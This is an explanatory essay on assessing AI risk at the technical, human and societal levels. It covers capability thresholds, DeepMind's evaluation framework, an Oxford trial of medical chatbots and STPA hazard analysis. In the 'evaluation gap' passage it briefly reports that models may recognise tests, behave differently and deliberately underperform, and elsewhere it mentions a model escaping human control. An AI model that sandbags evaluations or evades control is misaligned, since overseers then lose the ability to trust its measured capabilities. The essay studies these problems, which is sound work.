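# Assessing AI risk at the technical, human and societal levels, and the role of societal adaptation

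## Why a test of the model alone does not settle how dangerous it is

AI risk assessment is the practice of estimating how much harm an AI system could cause and deciding what to do about it. Developers assess their own models before release, and government institutes, outside testers and academics also assess them. Most of this work concerns general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots and coding agents, which can carry out many kinds of task. The most capable are called frontier AI. Assessors usually start by testing the model, which is the trained program at the core of a product. They give it tasks and record what it can do.

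The harm an AI capability causes also depends on the people who use the model and on the institutions around them, from email providers to hospitals. Researchers have therefore built frameworks that cover both, and some of these frameworks include ways a society can reduce the harm without changing the AI itself. The vocabulary and much of the thinking come from safety engineering, which developed around aircraft, reactors and chemical plants.

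### Hazard, harm and risk

Harm is damage to something people value, such as life, health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Safety engineers routinely use these definitions of hazard and risk, which also appear in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that a frontier system is safe. A can of petrol is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk is small in a locked shed and large beside a stove.

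Some standards define "risk" more broadly. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prioritise the narrower definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, because they are concerned with protecting people. The narrower sense is also the usual one in AI safety.

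The risk from a model can vary widely while its capability stays the same. Suppose a language model writes an email telling an employee that a project deadline falls today and that she should open a link. The email is routine if her manager sends it, but the same words are phishing if a fraudster sends them and the link leads to a page that steals her password. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) point out in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that the malicious part is on the linked page, which the model never sees. A developer would have to stop a model from writing emails to be sure that it never writes a phishing email.

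In a hypothetical case, a fraudster sends 10,000 such messages, and one in 50 people who receive one clicks. If the email provider's filters stop 99% of the messages, two people reach the fake page. If the filters stop only half, 100 people reach it. The model has the same ability in both cases, so any test of the model alone would give the same score.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse, and allow exceptions even there. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them afterwards, so it makes sense to build models that refuse to produce them. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it because a model cannot determine whether the person depicted agreed. Many developers block all nudity anyway, since that restricts users far less than blocking all email would. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*,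 a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket form of the claim. Some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and deciding which takes judgement.

The objection is fair, and the exceptions already cover part of it. The email argument is also strongest when a model receives only a single request. As Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note, a developer who reviews hundreds of requests from one account has much more information. An AI agent that builds the fake login page as well as the email can also see the incriminating part.

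### From threat scenario to safeguard

A narrow technical assessment bases its judgement of risk mainly on tests of the model and on the developer's own safeguards. It starts from a threat scenario, such as a person with no scientific training using a chatbot to make and release a pathogen. The developer works out which abilities would matter in that scenario, then tests for them. These tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a model or its components can do, apart from real users and settings. They may use a fixed set of questions or "red-teaming", in which experts try any method they can think of to get dangerous help from the model.

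The developer compares the result with a threshold chosen in advance, such as the ability to give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. A model that crosses the threshold gets stronger safeguards, which might include tighter security, limits on access and live monitoring of use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these arrangements "if-then commitments", and they form the core of the safety rules that most leading developers now publish. A developer can add safeguards without being certain that a model has crossed the threshold. Several did so for new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule it out.

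Developers have good reasons to work this way. They can run the tests before anyone outside the company has used the model, repeat them on the next model and compare the scores. They also control both the tests and the safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give another reason in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*: capabilities are much easier to measure than risk, and estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable.

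Other industries set their limits in terms of risk. In American aviation, Koessler and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 for each plant, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Capability thresholds usually don't include a probability of harm in a known setting, as these limits do. Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often leave out the circumstances that determine how likely it is, such as who the attackers are.

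Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then trace the paths from a model's abilities to actual harm to find the level of capability at which the risk becomes excessive. That level becomes the threshold. The proposal is sensible, but the threshold still depends on assumptions about society, because anyone tracing those paths has to assume something about how many people would try to cause the harm and how well the defences would hold. Outsiders may never see those assumptions.

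Model tests may also be popular because it is convenient to treat safety as a property of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that if it were one, a company could establish that its product was safe, and everyone would know whom to blame when the guarantee failed. They add that a developer may prefer not to build the best possible hacking tool out of its own model, because it might discover a danger it cannot fix.

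Tests can also mislead about the model itself. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between a model's results before release and its behaviour in the world. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may act differently, and in experiments some have underperformed. When researchers in one study adjusted language models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely changed. In another study, covering more than 300,000 real interactions, models that scored well on medical benchmarks still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

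Testing models is still useful despite these two results, and a better test might well have caught the warm models' errors. But the researchers could not have learned from testing a model alone how many people would follow its bad advice, or whether a doctor or pharmacist would have stepped in.

### Technical, human and societal levels

An assessor can look for harm at three levels. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, turned this division into a framework. The assessor asks a different question at each level, and the phishing email can illustrate these questions.

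- **Technical:** what can the model do? In small tests of their own, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails for a particular person from public information. That is a capability evaluation.
- **Human:** what happens when people use it? An assessor might study whether recipients click more often, or whether a fraudster works faster with the model than without it. Studies of this kind are human interaction evaluations, and they include effects on the users themselves.
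- **Societal:** what does widespread use do to the world around it? Here the matters to study include total losses from fraud and whether people stop trusting messages from their bank. A systemic impact evaluation deals with such effects on society, the economy, institutions or the environment.

Long before generative AI, safety engineers also began to look beyond individual components. Their older methods came from industries that handled dangerous materials in confined, predictable processes. Engineers worked out how each component of a plant could fail and treated the sum of those findings as the safety of the whole. Weidinger and colleagues argue, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that this approach fails where people and software interact freely. Accidents can then result from the interactions even when every part works. In the phishing case, the model writes good English,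 the mail server delivers the message and the link opens the right page, yet someone loses her password. System safety, the branch of engineering that deals with such cases, has its own hazard analysis methods for tracing them.

Engineers who certify a self-driving car already assess it for particular roads, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with the "upstream" work typical of frontier AI, which considers dangers not tied to a particular application, such as a model's ability to escape human control. Downstream work is hard for a general-purpose model because nobody can list all the situations in which it will be used.

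An approach that considers both the machine and its surroundings is called "sociotechnical". It holds that people and technology together determine whether a system works and whether it does harm. Some researchers also want the term to cover money and power. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) summarises a Stanford meeting where the philosopher Seth Lazar called for technical work to be accompanied by an equally robust understanding of incentives and power relations. On that view, a laboratory study of users would still leave out a good deal.

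### Changing the AI or changing society

If harm depends on more than the model, people can reduce it in more than one place. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of measure, which act at different points on the causal chain from building an AI system to the damage it does. A capability-modifying intervention changes which AI capabilities developers build or who can get them. For example, a company might train its model to refuse certain requests or offer it only to vetted customers. Societal adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and reduces the expected harm by changing something else. For example, an employer might train staff to spot phishing or limit the number of employees with access to sensitive files.

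Climate policy has the same division. Mitigation means cutting emissions to limit warming, and adaptation means preparing for the warming that happens anyway, for example by building sea walls. Few people in climate policy would now pursue only one of them. Bernardi and colleagues draw the parallel with climate policy and cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

AI researchers have been moving in the same direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) added societal resilience to a research agenda that previously covered risk assessment, development and control. Resilience here means a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. Its stated reason for the addition was that growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents had shown that prevention alone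 was not enough.

The burden of adapting to AI usually falls on people other than the developer. Once any video might be fake, for example, everyone has to make an effort to check what they watch. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour defences outside the model, admit that these defences place a great burden on the rest of society, and they think developers should bear some of it.

Britain's roads show that adaptation can reduce the harm a technology does, but that it can take many decades. Pedestrian collisions rose as cars spread and later fell. Bernardi and colleagues attribute the drop in pedestrian deaths partly to speed limits and road safety campaigns. Transport Scotland's *Reported number of casualties*, an annual series that goes back to 1950, shows a long decline in Scottish road deaths from 1978, with 134 in 2025. Great Britain had 1,538 road deaths that year, according to government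 figures relayed by UKROEd, a road safety body. Deaths and serious injuries together, however, were 3% above their recent average. More than a century after cars arrived, the government is still trying to reduce the harm they do. Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025* records that in January 2026 it adopted its first national casualty targets in more than a decade, including a 65% cut in deaths and serious injuries by 2035.

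Society took just as long to adapt to smoking. According to ASH's *Smoking Statistics Fact Sheet 2025* (2025), 82% of British men smoked in 1948, and smoking among women peaked at 45% in the mid-1960s. National surveys show a decline among adults since 1974. ONS's *Adult smoking habits in the UK* (2025) estimates that 10.6% of UK adults smoked cigarettes in 2024. The 1948 figure for men also includes pipes and cigars, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the fall is far too large to be explained by that difference. Bernardi and colleagues stress that governments took decades to act after the harm was widely understood.

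Neither parallel is perfect, because cars themselves became safer and a fall in the number of smokers means less use of the product. The two histories are good evidence that deliberate policy can reduce the harm from something already in wide use, but weaker evidence that a society can do it quickly or while the technology keeps changing. Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

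Considering a model's surroundings can make it seem safer or more dangerous than its test score suggests, but the new judgement can also be mistaken or go out of date. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that using openly downloadable models to search automatically for software flaws added little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what already remained with existing technology and defences. By July 2026 Casper and colleagues were reporting that new models had raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. The earlier judgement may have been right for the models of its day, and defenders can use the new ability too, but an assessor relying on that judgement in 2026 would have needed to check it again. For any AI risk, an assessor therefore needs to establish whether looking beyond the model changed the verdict and whether that change was right.

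## Google DeepMind's three layers of safety evaluation

In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework for assessing generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. The framework has three layers called capability, human interaction and systemic impact, which correspond to the technical, human and societal levels. Each layer adds more context to the assessment. The researchers also listed the safety evaluations that existed at the time and found that most assessed only the capability layer.

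An evaluation in this framework has four steps. The evaluator chooses a target, such as the risk of harmful stereotypes, picks something measurable to represent it, takes the measurement, and judges whether the result is good enough. Choosing what to measure can go wrong in many ways. One stereotyping test measured how strongly a language model associated certain pairs of words, including "Norwegian" and "salmon". That association is harmless, so a bad score on the test did not reliably mean a harmful model.

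### What each layer covers

At the capability layer, evaluators study the model and its parts. They look mainly at its outputs, but also the training data, the filters that block unwanted material and the energy the model uses for each answer. Human annotators judge some outputs against written criteria. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known right answers, are cheaper and easy to repeat, so developers run them throughout training. Evaluators can use other models as well as people for red-teaming.

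All of these methods can mislead. Annotators rarely resemble the general public, benchmarks tend to cover less than their titles suggest, and red-teamers can only try attacks they think of. Weidinger and colleagues note that people typically discover new kinds of failure after a system is released to the public.

Human interaction evaluations always need human participants. In a behavioural experiment, researchers isolate one mechanism, for example by testing whether users trust an assistant more when it seems human. User research examines a particular product, in a laboratory or a workplace such as a hospital, and can reveal uses the designers never intended. Companies can also monitor a live service. On one platform where people practised the board game Go with an AI teacher, researchers could see how the players' skill and style changed afterwards.

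These studies are slow and expensive. Those with few participants miss small effects, and the volunteers are often educated people from rich countries. Monitoring reaches far more people but rarely shows what caused a change. In a later talk, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of AI systems*, Weidinger also listed consent among the open problems of user studies. Even a good study of users leaves out the effects on everyone else.

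Systemic impact evaluations assess those wider effects, for example on jobs, public trust or the water supply near a data centre. Some harms are too slight to notice in any one conversation but add up over millions of them. Others exist only across a group of users. If thousands of writers rely on the same model, each may be pleased with the result while their stories grow more alike.

To study effects on this scale, evaluators can run a pilot in one institution before a wider release, track indicators such as employment, or make a forecast. Pilot results may not hold after a wider release, since one firm's advantage from a tool can disappear once its competitors have it too. Forecasts about work usually compare a model's abilities with the tasks in a job. The comparison shows which workers the technology is likely to affect, but not whether they will become more productive or lose their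 jobs.

The most serious difficulty with this layer is timing. Weidinger and colleagues accept that nobody can measure a societal harm until enough people have used a system for long enough. Early evaluation can still shape the design, but it is less accurate than evaluation done later, when the damage may already have happened. This problem is called Collingridge's dilemma. They propose evaluating repeatedly over a system's life, using forecasts and the record of comparable technologies until real data are available. That suits a chatbot whose owner can update or withdraw it, but it helps much less with a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

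### How the layers connect

Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, draw the layers as concentric circles, with capability at the centre and systemic impact on the outside. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once instead of in sequence from laboratory to launch. Before a model is finished, one team can inspect its training data while another studies why people believe false claims and a third examines how an earlier technology affected employment.

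The boundaries between the layers are also gradual. Red-teaming normally shows what a model can produce, but if evaluators also record how much effort the tester needed to get a harmful answer, they learn something about human interaction from the same session. Similarly, evaluators can measure a model's energy use in isolation, but the damage depends on the local electricity grid and on where the data centre gets its cooling water.

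The layers influence each other in both directions. Developers adjust their models using the judgements of human annotators, so the annotators' opinions and backgrounds affect the models' outputs. A problem at one layer can also be an early sign of problems at another. For example, if a system works badly for speakers of one dialect, those speakers may be disadvantaged as a group once employers and public services adopt it.

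### Misinformation as a test case

Weidinger and colleagues work through one harm, misinformation, at all three layers. They define it as false or misleading information, which people often spread without meaning to deceive. The concept is too broad to measure directly, so they break it into narrower ones.

The obvious thing to test at the capability layer is factual accuracy. Evaluators can check a model's statements against Wikipedia or a database of facts, or use the TruthfulQA benchmark, which measures how often a model gives false answers it has picked up from human writing. These tests work best on settled questions. They go out of date when knowledge changes, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic, and they are hard to apply to images and sound.

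Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether anyone will be misled. Few people would believe a generated video of a cat scuba diving, but a genuine photograph with a false caption can fool many. The researchers therefore propose measuring credibility as well, which evaluators can estimate from how closely a generated image resembles real ones, although some automatic scores agree poorly with human judgement. They also propose measuring social relevance, because a fake video of police brutality could do more damage shortly before an election than at other times. Journalists and fact-checkers would have to draw up the criteria, which would differ from country to country.

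Evaluation at the human layer covers deception and persuasion. Researchers can test whether people mistake synthetic material for real, and whether seeing it changes their beliefs. Several experiments had already found that AI-generated misinformation could deceive people more easily than human-written misinformation. Others found that repeated exposure to a false claim made people more likely to believe it, and that viewers were better at spotting fake videos of people who resembled them demographically.

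Human studies can also change the assessment of a safeguard. If a platform labels AI-generated pictures and its detector works well, a capability evaluation would count that as a success. But psychologists have found an "implied truth effect", in which putting warnings on some false items makes people more inclined to believe items without them. If the detector catches only half of the fakes, the labels might make the other half more convincing. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing for this effect with generative AI, since most of the evidence came from older kinds of false news.

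At the systemic layer, evaluators can track public trust in the media and measure how much synthetic falsehood is circulating. They can also check whether watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI-generated material, survive cropping and resizing. A fall in trust in the news could be due to AI, but it could equally be due to social media or a political scandal, so the cause is hard to establish. A comparison group helps. For example, one team compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to a generative AI system, to see whether the system was reducing what people contribute to the open web. Researchers can rarely find such a comparison. When they use a sudden policy change instead, they need strong assumptions about how the change affected people's use of AI and how that use affected the outcome.

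An incident from May 2023 shows why all three layers matter. An AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as fact, and the US stock market briefly fell. A capability test could have shown in advance that a model could make such a picture, and a user study might have shown that people would believe it. Neither would have shown whether newsrooms would check the picture before reporting the explosion, or how quickly the market would recover.

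The case study is a catalogue of possible measurements, with examples from many separate studies. It does not evaluate a single AI system at all three layers and reach a verdict. It is good evidence that researchers can measure misinformation in several useful ways, but it does not test whether the extra measurements lead to better decisions.

### What the 2023 survey counted

To find out how much of this work was already being done, Weidinger and colleagues compiled every relevant evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Each entry had to be an academic paper or online report containing an evaluation, which could be a dataset with a way of scoring answers or the use of a method such as red-teaming or a user study. The researchers left out tests that looked suitable but that nobody had yet applied to a generative AI system.

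The researchers then coded each entry by layer, form of output tested and area of harm. The six areas covered harms such as offensive stereotypes, fraud, lost privacy and environmental damage. Weidinger and Isaac report that 85.6% of the evaluations dealt with capability, 9.1% with human interaction and 5.3% with systemic impact. The researchers call this shortage of human and systemic evaluations the context gap.

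They also found few evaluations of leaks of private or dangerous information, threats to people's autonomy, or social and environmental costs. Even popular subjects had narrow tests. Of 83 evaluations of how AI systems represent social groups, 17% measured the association between binary gender and occupation. This was partly a matter of convenience. Two of the best-known tests, Winogender and Winobias, began as ways to study how language models work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later adopted them as general measures of bias, and researchers applied the same narrow idea to image generators. Prejudice about age, religion or disability received far less attention.

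The third gap concerned the form of output. Three-quarters of the evaluations covered only text. The researchers found four for audio and none for video, although systems that generated convincing speech and music already existed. They point out that different forms of output can be harmful in combination even when each is harmless alone. For example, the caption "these smell bad" is harmless under a picture of a skunk but may be harassment under a picture of a group of people.

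It is easy to read too much into these percentages. Each entry counts once, whether it is a set of automated questions or a long study of a hospital. Benchmarks are cheaper to produce than user studies, so there would probably be more of them even in a well-balanced field, and nobody has established the right proportion. The list also depended on which evaluations one group of researchers knew about. The empty categories are more informative than the exact shares, because where no test existed, as with video, evaluators had no ready-made tool.

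### Coverage since 2023

Many of the same researchers soon repeated the exercise with a more systematic search in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites and developers' documentation, and invited submissions from other researchers. They reviewed more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023 and found the same three gaps. Among 95 evaluations of stereotypes and toxic content, 23% measured bias through associations between gender and occupation. Human and systemic evaluations were less rare for some subjects, notably social and environmental harms and threats to autonomy.

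The better search makes the original finding more credible, but it is not independent confirmation because the team again came from Google DeepMind. The search also covered only English-language work. Both lists closed in 2023, so the 85.6% figure describes the field at that time and is weak evidence of the balance in late 2026.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a larger and more recent study, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored each on its coverage of seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no mention of the subject, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand how the evaluators reached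 their result.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of the difference probably comes from how the team found its sources. It searched for outside evaluations of each subject, so nearly all the studies it found contained relevant information, while a developer's report scored zero on any subject it left out. The scores also measure only how much detail a report gives, so a detailed account of a badly designed test could still receive full marks.

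The comparisons within one company avoid the first of these problems. Meta, for example, reported fully on bias for its early OPT and Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Reporting on environmental costs dropped across the industry after the third quarter of 2023. The overall trend was less steady, with the average across all seven subjects rising from 0.28 for models released in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 for those released in the third.

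Interviews with ten people at companies and non-profit developers suggest why. One said that "the environment has become a touchy subject", so companies avoid looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said that, in the current political climate, the company played down bias. Some other omissions occur because there are few reliable ways to measure privacy risks or labour conditions. Difficulty of measurement cannot explain why companies stopped publishing energy figures they had published before.

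Reuel and colleagues cannot update the three-way split from 2023, because they deliberately left out evaluations of effects on people and society. They studied what a developer could report about a model before anyone built a product with it. Their results still make the older finding look more worrying, because developers were reporting less on several subjects that they could assess without recruiting users.

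### A trial of medical advice

If the human layer is worth evaluating, studies of users should sometimes contradict the results of testing a model alone. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They studied whether chatbots help members of the public decide what is wrong with them and what to do about it. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, health authorities were already considering chatbots as a first point of contact for patients.

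The team worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios. According to Reuters (2026), they ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. The researchers first gave the full text of each scenario to three language models: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3 from Meta and Command R+ from Cohere. They then recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and assigned each at random to one of four groups. Three groups used one of the models. The control group used whatever source its members would normally choose, which AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes as typically an online search engine. Participants had to name a condition that fitted the scenario and choose a suitable course of action. heise online reports these results:

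| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | about 43% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |

The models had much of the necessary knowledge, but their users did worse than the control group at identifying the condition and no better at deciding what to do. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told Science News that "people struggle to get useful advice from it" (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). A health service that relied on the 94.9% figure would have badly overestimated how much the chatbots could help.

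The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that the user seemed to be at fault in about half of the failed conversations, because they typed too little or left out the most important symptoms. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but omitted details of their severity, location and frequency. The model suggested indigestion, but with those details it would probably have recognised gallstones.

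The comparison with the control group is the most useful part of the trial because participants in all four groups faced the same task. The 94.9% and 34.5% figures measure performance on different tasks. The researchers gave the models a tidy written case, while the participants had to decide what to mention and which suggestions to believe. For the choice of action, which matters most to a patient's safety, the trial found that the chatbots brought no benefit over people's usual sources and no clear added harm, or marginal risk.

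The participants were also acting out written scenarios. A person in real pain can add details as the symptoms change, and may describe the pain more fully or be too frightened to think clearly. The trial didn't measure anyone's health. It is strong evidence that the models' test scores failed to predict how well people would do when using the models, but weaker evidence about how many patients chatbots help or harm.

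One might object that the fault lay in the capability test. Doctors ask patients for missing details, and a model that failed to ask about the stomach pain arguably lacked a basic medical skill. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) develops this argument. Most medical benchmarks start from a well-organised case, so they don't test whether a model can turn a vague complaint into one. This skill is important. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis in 66 cases. The 2026 paper proposes scoring whether a model asks the key questions before it gives advice, and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

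Such a test could catch much of what went wrong in Oxford at a fraction of the cost of a trial. Its designers would still have to watch people to learn what real patients leave out. The best use of an expensive user study may therefore be to improve the cheap tests that developers run every week.

Small changes in a test's wording can alter the result. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (February 2026) examined how urgently OpenAI's health chatbot told patients to seek care. The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one with measurements such as laboratory results. They also varied details such as the patient's race and sex and any obstacles to getting care. In clear emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than patients needed 51.6% of the time.

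That figure came from only four written cases, each in 16 variants. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined the published data and found that the chatbot had underestimated one emergency out of four on the basic version of those cases. The study also tested six newer models on the original prompts, and their advice was acceptable 81.8% of the time. More natural wording changed the kind of mistake the models made. They tended to underestimate the danger when a description was sparse and to overstate it when the prompt included objective signs of illness. Many of the Oxford participants gave their chatbots sparse descriptions.

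The models in the Oxford trial all came out in 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Newer models might ask better questions or cope better with incomplete answers. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models and a control group without a chatbot. The closest large study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), was offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app. Participants prepared for a doctor's appointment with either a basic chatbot or one of two more structured assistants. Users of the structured assistants were more likely to report feeling prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive. Medical safety ratings were similarly high for all three systems.

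These results are encouraging about current models and suggest that a better-designed conversation can help. But every participant used a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether people would have done as well with a search engine or a sheet of paper. Feeling prepared is also different from making a better decision. Much of the field has the same weakness. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review from September 2026, found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care, which relied mainly on what people said about their own views and use. Where researchers asked whether people would follow a chatbot's advice, they mostly recorded intentions rather than what people did.

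Evaluating more than the model itself changed the conclusion about the 2024 models, and the control group gives good reason to think the new conclusion is right. The trial can't show whether a chatbot released this autumn helps patients. A company that wants to claim its newer model does so now has a clear trial design to follow, and running the trial would cost little compared with training the model.

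### Who evaluates and who decides

Weidinger and colleagues assign the main responsibility for each layer to whoever is best placed to evaluate it. Model developers should evaluate capabilities, because they know the system and decide what goes into it, but outsiders should also test capabilities to check the developers' work. Companies that build applications should study the people who use them. Governments, civic groups and other outsiders should take the lead on systemic impacts, which may take years to study and require specialist knowledge of fields such as finance or public health.

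The division is sensible but leaves a lot of power with the companies. One company often builds both the model and the application, and holds the usage records that outsiders need to study systemic impacts. Reuel and colleagues found the same dependence on developers in their seven subjects. Outside researchers can test a model for bias, but they cannot work out its energy use or its data workers' wages unless the developer supplies figures. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations are often run only when they help to sell a product, affect the business or are legally required.

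Weidinger and colleagues want evaluation results to reach decision-makers in time to delay or stop a release. They would keep the teams that check safety separate from those that build the model. They would also keep some tests secret from developers, who could otherwise improve the score without improving the system, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

The Google DeepMind researchers acknowledge that no set of evaluations will be complete. Some studies would themselves do harm, for example by collecting sensitive information about a vulnerable group. The choice of what to measure also reflects somebody's values. The researchers therefore want incident records, a way for people to report harm and have it put right, and companies prepared to suspend a system already in use.

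Google DeepMind's researchers say much less about how to combine the results from the three layers into one decision, and they give no rule for cases where the results conflict. They think expert groups, democratic institutions or inclusive public deliberation should set the standard for "safe enough", and that the standard should vary with the use, since factual errors matter more in a news service than in a tool for writing stories.

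The medical trial shows how much depends on that missing rule. Suppose a regulator were deciding whether to let one of the Oxford chatbots advise patients. The chatbot would pass if the regulator judged only its knowledge. If a poor result at any layer could block it, the regulator would reject a chatbot that left people choosing about as well as they did with their usual sources. If the regulator relied on systemic evidence, it might wait years to learn whether the chatbot had kept people with minor complaints out of crowded clinics or kept seriously ill people at home.

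A regulator could avoid some of this by asking at every layer whether people are better or worse off with the system than without it. The Oxford team could answer that for a single decision because it had a control group. Benchmarks rarely include one, and at the systemic layer researchers usually have to find one by luck, as the Stack Overflow team did. Even with a good comparison, someone would still have to decide how many patients it is acceptable to worry needlessly in order to catch one more emergency.

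## Hazard analysis borrowed from safety engineering

An evaluator could have good measurements from all three of Google DeepMind's layers and still not know how a mistake at one layer leads to an accident at another. System safety has methods for tracing that path, and in the past few years researchers have begun to apply one of them, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to AI.

### Accidents as failures of control

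Engineers who checked a plant part by part tended to model an accident as a chain of breakdowns. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen asked whether such models still suited a fast-changing world. The people who manage a dangerous activity range from legislators through managers and work planners to operators. Traditionally, a separate academic discipline studied each level, with psychologists studying the operator's controls, for example, and legal scholars the rules. Rasmussen wanted a model that covered all the levels together.

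*Designing System Reforms*, a later paper on preventing accidents, explains two of his ideas. The first is "vertical integration", which means that decisions made at the top are reflected in daily work and information from daily work reaches the top. A rule on rest breaks does little good if the staff rota leaves no time for them, and a minister cannot fix an unworkable rule if nobody reports the problem. The second is "migration", in which people keep adapting their work to outside pressures and the changes can gradually weaken safeguards. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes this as a drift towards the boundary of safe performance, driven by the wish to save effort and money. Each step may be reasonable, so investigators may find no single decision to blame.

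Nancy Leveson of MIT built a fuller theory in the early 2000s that treats safety as a matter of control. A system is safe as long as certain constraints hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and accidents happen when nothing enforces those constraints well enough. A controller, which may be a person, a computer program or an organisation, enforces them. It acts on a process, receives feedback about the result, and chooses its next action using a "process model", which is its current picture of the situation. This model consists of beliefs in a person and stored data in a computer.

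*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates the theory with a spacecraft that crashed on landing. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, the computer received a signal that the craft had touched down, and the computer switched off the thrusters. Slides from INCOSE, an international society of systems engineers, give the craft's height at that moment as 40 metres. The software did what its designers had told it to do after a landing, but it had wrongly registered that the craft had landed.

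### The four steps of STPA

STPA uses this theory to look for accidents before they happen. The standard instructions, in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), have four steps.

1. **Name the losses.** The analysts list the outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. They then list the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. They also draw a boundary around the parts of the system that somebody involved can control.
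2. **Draw the control structure.** A diagram shows each controller, the actions it can take and the feedback it receives. Those with the most authority usually go at the top.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For every action on the diagram, the analysts consider four possibilities. The controller might fail to act, act when it is dangerous to do so, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or act for too long or too short a time.
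4. **Trace the scenarios.** The analysts work out why a controller might do any of these things. Its feedback may be missing or late, its process model may be out of date, or its goals may conflict. Each scenario then suggests a safety requirement.

### A triage assistant in a hospital

Suppose an emergency department uses a language model to help with triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The model reads the patient's record and proposes a category, which a nurse accepts or changes. A health regulator decides whether hospitals may use the product. The loss to prevent is death or lasting injury from delayed treatment. The hazard is a seriously ill patient in the low-urgency queue.

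| Level | Controller and action | Feedback | Unsafe action | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | The assistant proposes a category | Notes and vital signs in the record | It proposes "low urgency" for a patient with internal bleeding | The blood pressure in the record is an hour old |
| Human | The nurse accepts or changes the proposal | The patient's appearance and answers | The nurse accepts "low urgency" without examining the patient | The assistant has been right all week and the waiting room is full |
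| Societal | The regulator permits, restricts or suspends the product | Incident reports from hospitals | The regulator leaves the permission in place after a series of late treatments | Hospitals record the deaths by diagnosis, so nobody reports a triage error |

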